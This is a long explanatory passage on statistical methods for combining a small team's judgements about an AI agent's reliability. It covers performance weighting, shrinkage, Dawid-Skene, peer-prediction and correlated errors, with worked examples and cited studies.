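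A harder test used cross-validation, setting the weights on 80% of each study's questions, scoring the combination on the remaining 20%, and repeating this for every possible split (45 splits for a study with ten questions). Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, a result with a probability of about 0.001 if the two methods were equally good. The performance-weighted score was typically 3.4 times the equal-weighted score when the same questions were used to set and test the weights, but only 1.4 times on held-out questions.

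Cooke and colleagues later extended the data to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Performance weights did better in 42 of them. This is more an update than a replication, because the 49 studies build on the earlier 33 and Cooke developed the method.

Performance-weighted combinations did better because their ranges were narrower, which made them considerably more informative. Their average statistical accuracy on held-out questions was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A team that wants to know whether an agent's reliability is nearer 70% or 90% would value the narrower range, but a team that mainly fears overconfidence might prefer equal weights.

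Performance weights also improved single best estimates. Cooke and colleagues report that the medians of performance-weighted distributions were "65% closer to the truth" than the plain average of experts' medians. That figure comes from an error ratio of 1.65, which means errors were about 39% smaller. Combining the distributions with equal weights made errors about 32% smaller, and adding performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining the resulting distributions, which a team can do without scoring anyone.

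Cooke and colleagues tested whether some experts are really better or only luckier. They made 1,000 scrambled versions of each panel by randomly reassigning the answers to each question among its members. If the differences between experts were luck, the real panels should have looked like the scrambled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was higher than in 95% of its scrambled versions, whereas luck would produce two or three such studies. The researchers estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

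They conclude that this also undermines equal weighting. That conclusion is too strong for a small team, whose members may differ in ability even when the team lacks the data to tell who is better.

### The case for equal weights

Other researchers have found less benefit from performance weights. Colson and Cooke review a 2008 analysis by Robert Clemen, who left out one question at a time, set the weights on the rest and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage, but it was no longer significant when they extended the analysis to 40.

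Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Leaving out a question always shifts weight towards whoever got it wrong. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they get equal weights, so the combined probability of heads is 50%. Leaving out one tail gives the first expert four times the second's weight, which raises the combined probability of heads to 68%. This combination is then tested on the missing tail, to which it gives a probability of only 32%.

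The bias is real, but the example also shows that such weights can be fragile, since a single coin toss changed them from 1:1 to 4:1. Colson and Cooke say that removing one question can change an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of three or more. They also report that Lin and Cheng's figures differ substantially from those of the standard software for the classical model. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tested every possible split of the questions in 62 older studies and got results closer to Colson and Cooke's. Performance weights did better in 45 of the 62 studies. This support is not fully independent, because Mazzuchi also co-authored Cooke's 2020 paper.

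Performance weights can also fail on new questions. In one of the 33 studies, labelled San Diego, they looked clearly better than equal weights on the questions used to set them, but scored less than half as well as equal weights on held-out questions. A team that checks its weights only against the record it used to set them would not notice such a failure.

Part of the dispute comes from what the experts were estimating. In the classical model, experts give ranges for unknown quantities, and its tests mostly measure how good those ranges are. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that errors in experts' single best guesses have "fat tails", meaning that huge errors are common enough to keep averages from stabilising. Adding more experts then makes the average worse, however the analyst weights them. When experts give probability distributions instead,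 larger and more diverse panels help.

This warning applies more to some questions about AI than to others. An engineer's guess at how many hours a failed migration will cost could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and one such guess can ruin an average. A reliability estimate must be between 0% and 100%, so one of five equally weighted engineers can move the plain average by at most 20 percentage points. If the team averages log-odds instead, one extreme estimate can again ruin the average, because log-odds have no limits.

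Equal weights are also hard to beat for a simple statistical reason. Suppose five engineers estimate the agent's reliability, and each estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points. Their errors are independent and don't tend to be too high or too low. The table compares equal weights with a weight of 0.6 for the database engineer and 0.1 for each of the others.

| | Typical error, equal weights | Typical error, unequal weights |
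|---|---|---|
| She is twice as accurate as the others | 4.1 points | 3.6 points |
| She is no better than the others | 4.5 points | 6.3 points |

The unequal weights reduce the typical error by half a point if she is twice as accurate, but increase it by almost two points if she isn't. A team should therefore want stronger evidence the further it plans to move from equal weights.

Weights can also do little about errors that all the judges share. Nane and Cooke looked at where the true answers fell within each expert's distribution in a study of ice sheets. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation, and differences between experts explained about 2%. This suggests that most of the panel erred in the same direction on some questions, which reweighting would not fix. It doesn't show that the experts were equally good, because an expert whose ranges are much too narrow, with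 half the answers far below them and half far above, has the same average as a perfect one.

### How little twenty verdicts reveal

For yes-or-no verdicts, the optimal weight is the log-odds of a judge's competence, so an error in the estimated competence becomes an error in the weight. Suppose the database engineer has given 20 verdicts and 16 were right. Her estimated competence is 80%, which gives her a weight of 1.39. But a standard 95% interval for her competence (Wilson's) runs from 58.4% to 91.9%, which corresponds to weights from 0.34 to 2.43. With the highest weight she could overrule four colleagues whose competence is 60%, while with the lowest she would have less say than any one of them.

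A longer record narrows the range slowly. After 64 correct verdicts out of 80, the range for her weight would still be 0.84 to 1.93. The team may never collect 80 verdicts, because it rarely has to decide whether an agent is good enough for a new use. It could count verdicts on individual migrations instead, but those mainly test how well people review finished work, not how well they predict an agent's performance on untried work.

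Comparing judges is just as hard. If five engineers each had a competence of 70% and gave 20 verdicts, the best of them would typically get about five more right than the worst by chance. A team that mistook this gap for a difference in skill would give the luckiest engineer the most weight.

In the classical model, experts' weights can still depend heavily on which questions are used, even when there are more questions than usual. In a 2018 ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one set. For seven of them, the weight ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on which three questions the researchers left out.

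The standard remedy is *shrinkage*, which moves each judge's estimated competence part of the way towards the group's average. The shorter the record, the further it moves. Berend and Kontorovich show how to do this with a Beta distribution. If a judge has been right *k* times out of *m*, the weight is

ln((*α* + *k*)/(*β* + *m* − *k*)),

where *α* and *β* act like correct and incorrect verdicts that the judge had already given before the record began. If the judges err independently and their competences really do follow the assumed Beta distribution, this weight makes the group's decision as likely as possible to be right.

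If the team thinks its members are right about 70% of the time on average, and gives that belief the weight of 20 verdicts, then *α* is 14 and *β* is 6.

| Judge's record | Weight without shrinkage | Weight with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 16 right out of 20 | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| 13 right out of 20 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 3 right out of 3 | Infinite | 1.04 |
| No record | Undefined | 0.85 |

Without shrinkage, someone who had been right three times out of three would decide every vote. With it, that person counts for slightly less than the engineer with 16 right out of 20, and a newcomer starts with a sensible weight. The more verdicts the team's prior belief is worth, the closer every weight gets to 0.85, which is equal weighting. The team can therefore choose any point between equal weights and performance weights, and it should base that choice on the length of the record.

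Berend and Kontorovich compared such rules in simulations with five judges. In one simulation, weights calculated directly from the record became the best of the rules that had to estimate competence after about 13 verdicts per judge. In another, where the judges' competences could be anything from 0 to 100%, these weights needed about 60 verdicts per judge to outperform a cruder rule that weights each judge by estimated competence minus one half. The shrunken weights did best throughout the second simulation, but the competences were drawn from exactly the distribution that their formula assumed.

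A team can also drop its weakest judges and count the rest equally. In *Online Mixture of Experts*, Liu and Etesami (2025) prove that if every member has one vote and errors are independent, the best possible committee consists of the most competent judges, down to some cut-off. For example, if three judges are each right 80% of the time and two are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote of all five is right 86.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the best three. This method needs only a rough ranking of the judges, but a wrong ranking could exclude a good judge entirely.

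### Separate weights for separate kinds of work

The database engineer may judge the agent's migrations well but its interface code badly. Suppose she has been right on 9 of 10 migrations and 12 of 20 pieces of interface code. A single weight would use her overall accuracy of 70%, while separate weights would use 90% for migrations and 60% for interface code. The single weight ignores a difference that may be real, but the 90% figure is based on only ten cases.

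Partial sharing is a compromise that shrinks the estimate for each kind of work towards her overall rate. If the team treats the overall rate as worth ten verdicts, it adds seven correct and three incorrect verdicts to each record. Her estimated competence becomes 16/20, or 80%, for migrations and 19/30, or 63%, for interface code, which gives weights of 1.39 and 0.55. As she gives more verdicts on migrations, her estimate for migrations will depend less on her record elsewhere.

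Before the engineer has any record on a new kind of work, the team might set her starting weight a little above average if she wrote much of the relevant code, then adjust it as outcomes come in. The starting weight would be a guess about how well she judges, so it should count only as much as a few verdicts.

Item weights in the classical model similarly adjust each expert's influence within a single study. They use the information score for each question separately, so an expert who gives a wide range on an unfamiliar question counts for less on it. Colson and Cooke found that item weights often beat fixed ones when tested on the same questions used to set the weights, but their cross-validation covered only fixed weights.

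### Updating the weights after each outcome

The team can adjust the weights every time it learns an outcome, instead of recalculating them from the whole record. In Littlestone and Warmuth's *weighted majority algorithm*, everyone starts with a weight of 1, and the team might halve the weight of each judge who gets a verdict wrong. If the database engineer objects to a migration that the other four approve, and it fails, she keeps her weight of 1 and theirs drop to 0.5 each. After a second such failure their combined weight equals hers, and after a third she can outvote them.

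The rule comes with a guarantee. Whenever the weighted vote is wrong, judges with at least half the total weight must have been wrong, so halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total. But the total can never fall below the weight of the best judge. It follows that if *N* judges take part and the best of them makes *m* mistakes, the group makes at most

2.41(*m* + log₂ *N*)

mistakes. With five engineers, the best of whom makes four mistakes, the limit is 15. That isn't impressive, but it holds even if the judges share their errors or somebody picks the cases to fool them, which would break the assumptions behind the log-odds weights.

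If the judges give probabilities, the team can multiply each judge's weight by the probability that judge gave to what actually happened. When a migration fails, the team multiplies the weight of the engineer who gave it a 60% chance of success by 0.4, and the weights of the four who said 90% by 0.1. If all five began with equal weights, she now has half the total. When a migration succeeds, the multipliers are 0.6 and 0.9, so the others regain some of their share.

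This rule can shift too much weight to one judge. Suppose the agent's true reliability is 75%, and 60 of the next 80 migrations succeed. The engineer's share of the weight rises from 20% to 88%, and the weighted average falls from 84% to about 64%. With more outcomes, the average would settle at 60%, because the rule eventually gives all the weight to the judge whose probabilities fit the outcomes best. Weighting the two opinions equally would have given exactly 75%.

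Liu and Etesami criticise earlier updating methods for finding the best single expert when a group might do better. Their own methods search for the best committee or the best set of voting weights as the outcomes arrive. They tested these methods on language models that vote on answers, not on people, and a team of engineers would produce scored judgements far more slowly.

Multiplicative rules also adapt slowly when circumstances change. A judge who was often wrong about the old version of the agent may be right about the new one, but would start with almost no weight. To prevent this, the team can divide a small part of the total weight, say 5%, equally among the judges after each outcome. When the provider replaces the underlying model, the team can move all the weights most of the way back to equal.

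## Estimating weights when correct answers are unknown

A team can update its weights only after it learns the outcomes, and for some migrations it learns them late. A migration that stores prices with too few decimal places can run without errors for months, until the company takes its first order in a currency that needs more. By then, the provider may have replaced the version of the agent that wrote the migration.

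If the team counted every migration that it merged and never reversed as sound, it would be judging reviewers against their own verdicts, because they decide what gets merged. A reviewer who approves everything would appear right about every such migration, and an engineer who objected to a bad one would appear wrong until it failed.

Forecasters face similar delays. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) note in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* that questions about world politics can take months to resolve and that crowdsourcing platforms' rules make workers' past records hard to get. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate people's accuracy without knowing the correct answers. Most of the evidence concerns people who label text or forecast events, not people who judge AI.

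### The Dawid-Skene method

The best-known method, which Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, starts with a guess at the true labels and uses it to estimate each judge's error rates. It then uses those rates to revise the labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

Suppose the database engineer and four colleagues, A to D, each review the same six migrations. S means the reviewer called the migration sound, and F means faulty.

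| Migration | Database engineer | A | B | C | D | First guess that it is sound | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | S | F | S | S | 80% | 91% |
| 2 | S | S | S | F | S | 80% | 86% |
| 3 | F | F | F | F | S | 20% | 14% |
| 4 | F | F | S | F | F | 20% | 9% |
| 5 | S | S | S | F | F | 60% | 73% |
| 6 | F | F | S | S | S | 60% | 32% |

The first guess is the share of reviewers who said the migration was sound. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses a single accuracy for each reviewer and equal prior probabilities for the two labels.

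1. Estimate accuracy. The database engineer's verdicts have probabilities of 80%, 80%, 80%, 80%, 60% and 40% of being right under the first guess, an average of 70%. A also gets 70%, B gets 53%, and C and D get 60%.
2. Turn the accuracies into log-odds weights. These are 0.85 for the database engineer and A, 0.13 for B, and 0.41 for C and D.
3. Vote again. On migration 6, the two objectors now have a total weight of 1.69 and the three approvers 0.94. The difference of 0.75 corresponds to a 32% chance that the migration is sound, so the minority wins.

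Another round raises the estimated accuracy of the database engineer and A to 83%, and lowers the chance that migration 6 is sound to 7%.

The full method estimates two error rates for each judge and the share of items that are sound. Under the first guess, for example, D approved 57% of the faulty migrations and rejected 25% of the sound ones.

Further rounds would push the estimated accuracy of the database engineer and A towards 100%. Six migrations are too few to justify that estimate, and the only evidence for it is that the two always agree. In the simplified version, reversing every label and every judge's accuracy would fit the table equally well. Starting from the majority's view leads to the solution in which most judges are better than chance.

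The Dawid-Skene method can do well when judges differ in skill. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, trained language models on crowdworkers' labels for online comments and film reviews. One model identified personal attacks with 91.6% accuracy when trained on Dawid-Skene labels and 84.9% when trained on majority labels. The researchers had built the pool from the workers who agreed most and least with the correct answers, so the workers' skill varied unusually widely. On another dataset, labelled by trained raters of similar quality, Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than the majority.

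The method also needs several verdicts on each item. If only one engineer reviews each migration, as often happens, there is nothing to compare.

### Peer-based accuracy scores

When judges give probabilities, other people's forecasts can be used in place of the unknown outcome. A simple version scores each judge by the squared difference between their forecast and the average of the others. If the database engineer says 60% and her four colleagues each say 90%, she scores (0.6 − 0.9)² = 0.09. Each colleague is compared with an average of 82.5% and scores about 0.0056. Lower scores are better, so her score is sixteen times worse than theirs, even though nobody yet knows who is right.

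A single question gives little evidence of someone's accuracy, so researchers compute such scores over many questions. Wang and colleagues used five more sophisticated scores from research on *peer prediction*, which studies how to reward people for honest answers when nobody can check them. In theory, these scores rise with true accuracy under certain conditions. They ranked forecasters by score, kept the top tenth or the top ten people, whichever was more, and averaged their forecasts, either directly or as log-odds.

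They tested the rule on 14 sets of human forecasts. It was more accurate than four existing methods, including the plain average, and more consistent across datasets. The choice among the five scores made no significant difference. But because the rule keeps at least ten people, a team of five would keep everyone and get an equally weighted average. The tests therefore support using the rule to find a good subgroup in a crowd, but provide little evidence about weighting a handful of colleagues.

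### How agreement can penalise the judge who is right

Suppose the agent writes 40 migrations, of which 30 are sound. Four of the faulty ones crash, and everyone rejects them. The other six fail only when customers are using the database. Only the database engineer notices this, so the four colleagues approve them.

The full Dawid-Skene method starts by giving the six disputed migrations an 80% chance of being sound. Her colleagues agree with one another on all 40 migrations, so the method soon estimates that the colleagues are nearly always right and that the disputed migrations are almost certainly sound.

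| | Truth | Dawid-Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Database engineer | Makes no errors | Rejects one sound migration in six |
| Each colleague | Misses six of the ten faulty migrations | Makes no errors |
| Agent's reliability | 75% | 90% |

The method has wrongly attributed the errors to the one judge who was right, and more rounds reinforce this result. This happens because it assumes that judges err independently. If they did, four people would rarely miss the same six faults, so their agreement would be strong evidence that they were right.

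Other methods based on agreement have the same weakness. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) quotes a description of one such model in which "people who are close to the crowd answer are more expert".

Ghiasvand and colleagues saw the failure in a simulation with one annotator who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time. On five sets of questions, models trained on Dawid-Skene labels scored between 19% and 35%, while models trained on all the raw labels, unweighted, scored between 32% and 48%. This is a harsh test, because being right only 10% of the time is much worse than guessing. Real colleagues are more likely to be generally good judges who all miss the same kind of fault.

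### The surprisingly popular rule

Each judge gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will say yes. The *surprisingly popular* rule then selects the answer that is more common than the group predicted, so an informed minority's answer can win.

Suppose four of five engineers say the agent is reliable, but on average they had predicted that 90% would. "Not reliable" got 20% of the votes, more than the 10% they had predicted, so the rule chooses it.

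Some answers are popular whether or not they are true. McCoy and Prelec give an example that also works for agents. Suppose 80% of engineers form a good impression of a reliable agent, but 70% also form a good impression of an unreliable one, perhaps because it explains its work well. If the two kinds of agent are equally common, an engineer with a good impression should be 53% sure that the agent is reliable, and so will vote yes that it is. Most engineers will therefore vote yes whether or not the agent is reliable.

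Comparing the votes with the engineers' predictions indicates whether the agent is reliable, which the votes alone do not. Engineers who know these percentages but not which kind of agent they have will predict about 75% yes votes. A result of 80% is then higher than predicted and points to a reliable agent, while 70% is lower than predicted and points to an unreliable one.

The rule requires each impression to be more common when it is correct than when it is wrong. The judges must also roughly know how people would vote in both cases, and they must vote and predict honestly. Prelec's proof that the rule finds the best-supported answer further assumes infinitely many judges who reason perfectly.

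Under the model, people who give different answers should also make different predictions about others, because their own answers are evidence about what others will say. In one study that McCoy and Prelec cite, about half of a group of students said they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Those students predicted that 61% of others would too, while those who refused predicted 30%.

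With five judges, chance strongly affects the result. In the example with 80% and 70%, the surprisingly popular rule would be right about 60% of the time, and a simple majority would be right 55% of the time. With 500 judges, the rule would be right more than 99% of the time.

Each dissenter also has too much power in a small team. One vote out of five is 20%, so if the group expects more than 80% to say yes, a single "no" always wins. The database engineer could stop a bad agent this way, but a colleague who had misread a log file could also stop a good one.

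McCoy and Prelec built the idea into a statistical model that can also estimate people's expertise across several questions. They report that it performed well against other models in seven studies, on subjects including art prices and skin lesions. Wang and colleagues found that a related method did well on some of their forecasting datasets but not all. Neither group tested people judging AI.

### Colleagues who rate one another's competence

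The team could also ask people how good their colleagues' verdicts are. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) models a group in which some people vote and others only rate the voters, as when a conference chair decides how much to trust each reviewer. Each rater estimates every voter's competence and converts the estimate into a log-odds weight. The group then averages the weights that the raters gave each voter.

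The result is optimal if, for every voter, the geometric mean of the raters' estimated odds equals the voter's true odds, even if no single rater is right. Suppose the database engineer's competence is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. One rater estimates 96.4%, or 27 to 1, and another estimates 75%, or 3 to 1. The geometric mean is √(27 × 3) = 9, so she gets the correct weight of ln 9, or 2.20. But if both raters estimate twice her true odds, her weight is too high by ln 2, or 0.69, and adding raters with the same bias won't reduce the error. Abramowitz and colleagues say it is unclear when the geometric mean should be expected to equal the true odds.

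In their simulations, raters judge voters by how often they agree with them. A rater with competence *r* therefore thinks that a voter with competence *p* is right with probability

*rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*).

A rater who is right 60% of the time will estimate that a voter who is right 90% of the time is right 58% of the time. But any rater who is better than chance ranks the voters correctly, and that can be enough to get close to the best possible accuracy. In one example, five voters have competences of 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90%. A simple majority is right 82% of the time, compared with 90% using the best possible weights and 89.8% using the 60% rater's weights.

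The researchers also drew everyone's competence at random from between 50% and 100%, and repeated this 100,000 times for each group size.

| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five voters, simple majority | 89.7% |
| Four voters and one rater | 91.3% |
| Five voters and one rater | 93.6% |
| Five voters and ten raters | 93.7% |

Using one rater helped, but adding nine more made almost no further difference. But when competences could fall well below 50%, taking one person out of the vote to act as rater usually lowered accuracy in this set of simulations. A rater who is wrong more often than right gives negative weights to good voters and positive weights to bad ones.

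The finding about extra raters may not apply to a real team. In the model, each rater knows exactly how often they agree with each voter, so there is no random error for a second rater to average out. An engineer who has seen only ten of a colleague's verdicts can only estimate that rate roughly, so a second rater would probably help.

The model also keeps voters and raters separate, whereas five engineers would have to rate one another. *Distributed Weighting of Experts* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) mentions an earlier proposal for that case, which gives more weight to ratings from people who are highly rated themselves, similar to how Google's PageRank ranks web pages. But if the four colleagues rate by agreement, they will give one another high ratings and the database engineer a low one, and this scheme will amplify their view. Ratings based on general impressions may be no better, since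 Cooke and Aspinall report a negative correlation between the ratings experts receive from one another and their performance.

### Knowledge tests and learned expertise

*Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (Manfredi, 2026) proposes setting weights with a short test that the voters write themselves. Everyone submits multiple-choice questions on the topic, colleagues review them, and each person answers questions that they neither wrote nor reviewed. A right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a fraction of a point, so that guessing earns nothing on average.

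Manfredi's results come from proofs and calculations, and no people took such a test. Manfredi proves that weights that rise with competence increase the correct side's average lead whenever voters differ in competence. This doesn't guarantee more correct decisions, because unequal weights can also make the result more variable. In calculations for 501 voters and ten-question tests, accuracy did improve, though linear weights helped mainly when average competence was close to 50%. The paper doesn't consider strategic behaviour, such as people writing questions that favour themselves.

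For a team, the weak point is inferring competence from a test score. Suppose an engineer gets five out of ten four-option questions right, twice as many as guessing would give. After the penalty for wrong answers, the score is 0.33. One of Manfredi's formulas turns this into a weight of about −0.68, so the engineer's approval would count as an objection. (Two others keep every weight positive.) But knowing only half the material doesn't make the engineer's verdicts on the agent worse than a coin toss. Questions about the agent's past work would better measure the engineer's ability to judge it, but the team would need to know the correct answers.

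The method that Ghiasvand and colleagues propose, REALM, learns each annotator's expertise while training a language model on their labels. It treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

chance of the label = *β* × model's probability + (1 − *β*)/*K*,

where *β* is the annotator's expertise and *K* is the number of possible labels. If the model thinks a migration is 90% likely to be sound, and the annotator's expertise is 0.5, the chance that the annotator calls it sound is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25, or 70%. Training adjusts the model and the expertise values together. Unlike Dawid-Skene, this works when each item has only one label, because the model can learn from similar items.

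On the three real datasets with large differences in skill, the method beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. It also did much better than Dawid-Skene in the simulation with two bad annotators, scoring between 39% and 65%. The language model had presumably learned something about the answers before it saw any labels, so not all of its evidence came from the annotators.

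The estimates were poor on yes-or-no questions. In simulations with an annotator who was right 90% of the time, the learned expertise was between 0.81 and 0.99 on the four datasets with three or more possible answers, but about 0.3 to 0.4 on the dataset with only two. The three real datasets each had between 40 and 300 workers. Five engineers with 40 migrations have far too few verdicts to train a model this way.

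### Correcting the weights with a few verified cases

A team that can't wait for outcomes can still check a few migrations thoroughly. In the example with 40 migrations, suppose it tests three of the six that only the database engineer rejected, using a full copy of the database and realistic traffic, and all three fail. Someone other than the engineer should decide whether they passed, since the test is meant to check her verdicts.

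If the team marks those three as faulty and runs Dawid-Skene again, the method estimates that each colleague misses about 45% of faulty migrations, but it still gives the other three disputed migrations a 90% chance of being sound. This is because it treats the four approvals as independent evidence, although they all have the same cause.

Treating "only the database engineer objects" as one pattern and estimating how often migrations with that pattern are faulty is safer. With the Beta update, three faults in three checks give an expected rate of 4/5, or 80%. Each of the three unchecked migrations then has a 20% chance of being sound. If the 30 migrations that everyone approved are all sound, the agent's estimated reliability is 30.6/40, or 76.5%. Its true reliability is 75%, and the majority's estimate was 90%.

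After these checks, the team should also let her objection outweigh four approvals on migrations that fit this pattern. Her colleagues were wrong in all three checks, but the team shouldn't conclude that they are always wrong. It chose those cases because her colleagues disagreed with her, and they may well be right about most of the others.

Some evidence supports spending scarce expert time on disagreements. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), six language models labelled 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions, and experts then labelled and explained cases on which the models disagreed. A language model used the explanations to revise the labelling instructions. With the new instructions, models matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for instructions that experts had spent six months developing. The study improved instructions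 rather than weights, and nobody seems to have tested either correction on people judging an AI system.

The team's measure of disagreement would put the wrong migrations first. It gives a three-to-two split among five judges a score of 0.42 and a four-to-one split only 0.31, but methods based on agreement are most likely to be confidently wrong when only one judge objects. The team should therefore check some four-to-one splits despite their lower scores.

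When all the judges agree, the disagreement score is zero, even if they are all wrong. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) found that three model judges shared an error when marking 761 student assignments, giving the weakest work too many marks and the strongest too few. Combining their marks did not reliably improve accuracy, whether by averaging, weighting by past accuracy or using a variant of the surprisingly popular rule.

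The team therefore also needs to check a random sample of the migrations that everyone approved. Even if all ten migrations in a sample of ten are sound, the fault rate among such migrations could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

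## Shared errors and influence between judges

Five engineers can agree about a migration, or about the agent as a whole, and all be wrong in the same way. They may have a *shared bias*, an error that every judge consistently makes in the same direction. If nobody on the team tests migrations under live traffic, all five will overrate any agent whose mistakes appear only under live traffic. This seems to have happened in METR's trial, where developers and outside experts all expected AI to save time, but it made the work take longer.

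Their errors may instead be *correlated*, meaning they vary from one assessment to the next but tend to affect several judges at once. This could happen if four of the engineers watched the same unusually successful demonstration. Judges can also *influence* one another, which may spread one person's error to people who started with separate evidence.

### What averaging removes

Suppose each engineer's estimate equals the agent's true reliability, plus a shared bias *b*, plus a personal error whose typical size (standard deviation) is *s*. If any two engineers' personal errors have a correlation of *r*, the expected squared error of the plain average of *n* estimates is

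*b*² + *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

Averaging leaves the bias unchanged, because the average of five estimates that are all 10 points too high is also 10 points too high. The second term is the variance of the averaged personal errors. The variance of the summed errors consists of *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*², and dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*².

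The table gives the typical error of the average, in percentage points, when each engineer's personal error is typically 10 points.

| Judges | Independent errors, no bias | Correlation of 0.3, no bias | Correlation of 0.3, bias of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 11.4 |
| No limit | 0 | 5.5 | 11.4 |

Adding judges never reduces the bias *b*. With a bias of 10 points, even an unlimited number of judges would do worse than five unbiased judges with the same correlation.

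The team can't tell a shared bias from a correlated error on a single assessment, but it can over several, because the bias recurs. Suppose the five engineers have assessed four agents and overrated them by 10 points on average. With a correlation of 0.3, personal errors would typically move the average of four separate assessments by only 3.3 points, so much of the overestimate is probably bias. The team could subtract part of that overestimate from its next assessment. It can't correct a correlated error this way, because it can't predict the error's direction.

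### The effective number of judges

If *m* independent judges had the same typical error *s*, the squared error of their average would be *s*²/*m*. Setting this equal to the second term of the formula gives the effective number of judges:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With a correlation (*r*) of 0.3, five judges count as about 2.3 independent judges, and ten count as about 2.7. The effective number never exceeds 1/*r*, or about 3.3, however many people the team adds.

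The idea that dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). They found that the limits on what such sources can provide together tend to be "remarkably low", and that the value of each extra source can fall quickly. Survey statisticians use the same formula, which Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) credits to a 1965 textbook by Leslie Kish.

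The effective number measures only the second term of the error formula. If all five engineers overrate the agent by 10 points but their remaining errors are independent, they still count as five. An ordinary correlation won't reveal the bias either, because it measures each judge's errors relative to that judge's own average error.

### Giving weight to independence

A judge whose errors differ from everyone else's deserves extra weight, even if that judge is no more accurate. Suppose all five engineers are unbiased and have the same typical error. The four colleagues learned about the agent from the same sources, so their errors correlate at 0.8, while the database engineer's errors are uncorrelated with theirs.

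The best linear weights can be found in two steps.

1. Average the four colleagues. The variance of their average is *s*²(1 + 3 × 0.8)/4, or 0.85*s*². Together they are only slightly more accurate than one person.
2. Weight the two independent sources in inverse proportion to their variances. The database engineer gets 1/(1 + 1/0.85), or about 46%, and each colleague gets about 13.5%.

If she estimates the agent's reliability at 60% and each colleague estimates it at 90%, these weights give a combined estimate of 76%, compared with 84% for the plain average. Using the weights would reduce the typical error from 7.6 points to 6.8.

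Her best weight depends on how strongly her colleagues' errors correlate. It is 20% if their errors are independent, 38% at a correlation of 0.5, and 50% if they always make the same error. It also depends on her accuracy, so being different from the others is not enough to justify a high weight. If her typical error were 20 points instead of 10, her weight would fall to about 18%.

The correlations between judges' errors are hard to estimate. If two engineers' errors on 20 assessments show a correlation of 0.3, the 95% range for the true value runs from about −0.16 to 0.66. Five engineers have ten such correlations, and weights calculated from all of them can be strange. For example, if one judge's typical error is twice another's and their errors correlate at more than 0.5, the formula gives the less accurate judge a negative weight.

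A small team could use a cruder method and average the judgements within each group of people who share a source, then average the groups. In the example, this gives the database engineer 50% of the weight instead of 46% and barely changes the expected error. But the team needs a good reason for the grouping, because if the colleagues' errors were independent, giving her half the weight would raise the typical error from 4.5 points to 5.6.

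### How strongly people's errors correlate

Most evidence on people comes from experts estimating technical quantities. In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) examined panels of experts who had answered questions with known answers. For each question, Kallen and Cooke recorded whether each expert's median estimate was above or below the true value, then calculated how strongly these results correlated between experts.

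Eight experts in a nuclear safety study estimated how released material disperses, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.55. For five investment managers forecasting office rents in Dutch cities, the average was 0.32. The formula gives about 1.6 effective judges out of eight for the first group and 2.2 out of five for the second. These conversions are rough because the correlations are based only on the direction of each error, not its size.

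The nuclear panel's answers show both bias and correlated errors. Each of the eight experts guessed too low on more than half of the 23 questions, which suggests a shared bias. On eight questions, all eight experts guessed too low. If each expert had been just as likely to guess low but their errors had been independent, the expected number of such questions would have been less than one.

Kallen and Cooke rejected independence in about half of the panels. The other half may not have been independent either, since panels with fewer questions were less likely to show a significant result. A team with only twenty past judgements could easily miss a correlation that matters.

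Correcting for dependence did not reliably improve the result. Kallen and Cooke tried a method that builds the experts' average correlation into the formula for combining their distributions. In the nuclear study, the method's statistical accuracy was 0.0001, compared with 0.15 for equal weights. In the rent study, the figures were 0.02 and 0.12. This may be because the method assumes every pair of experts is equally dependent, whereas correlations in the nuclear panel ranged from 0.23 to 0.76.

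People labelling text may be less dependent. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators carried as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. For this estimate, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the hundred that people had given each item. This method treats annotators as interchangeable, so it can't show whether two particular people share a habit. None of these studies measured people judging an AI system's reliability.

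### Panels of model judges

Language models used as judges provide more data on shared errors, although they are only an analogy for a team of people. Kohli asked nine language models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the majority label from 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

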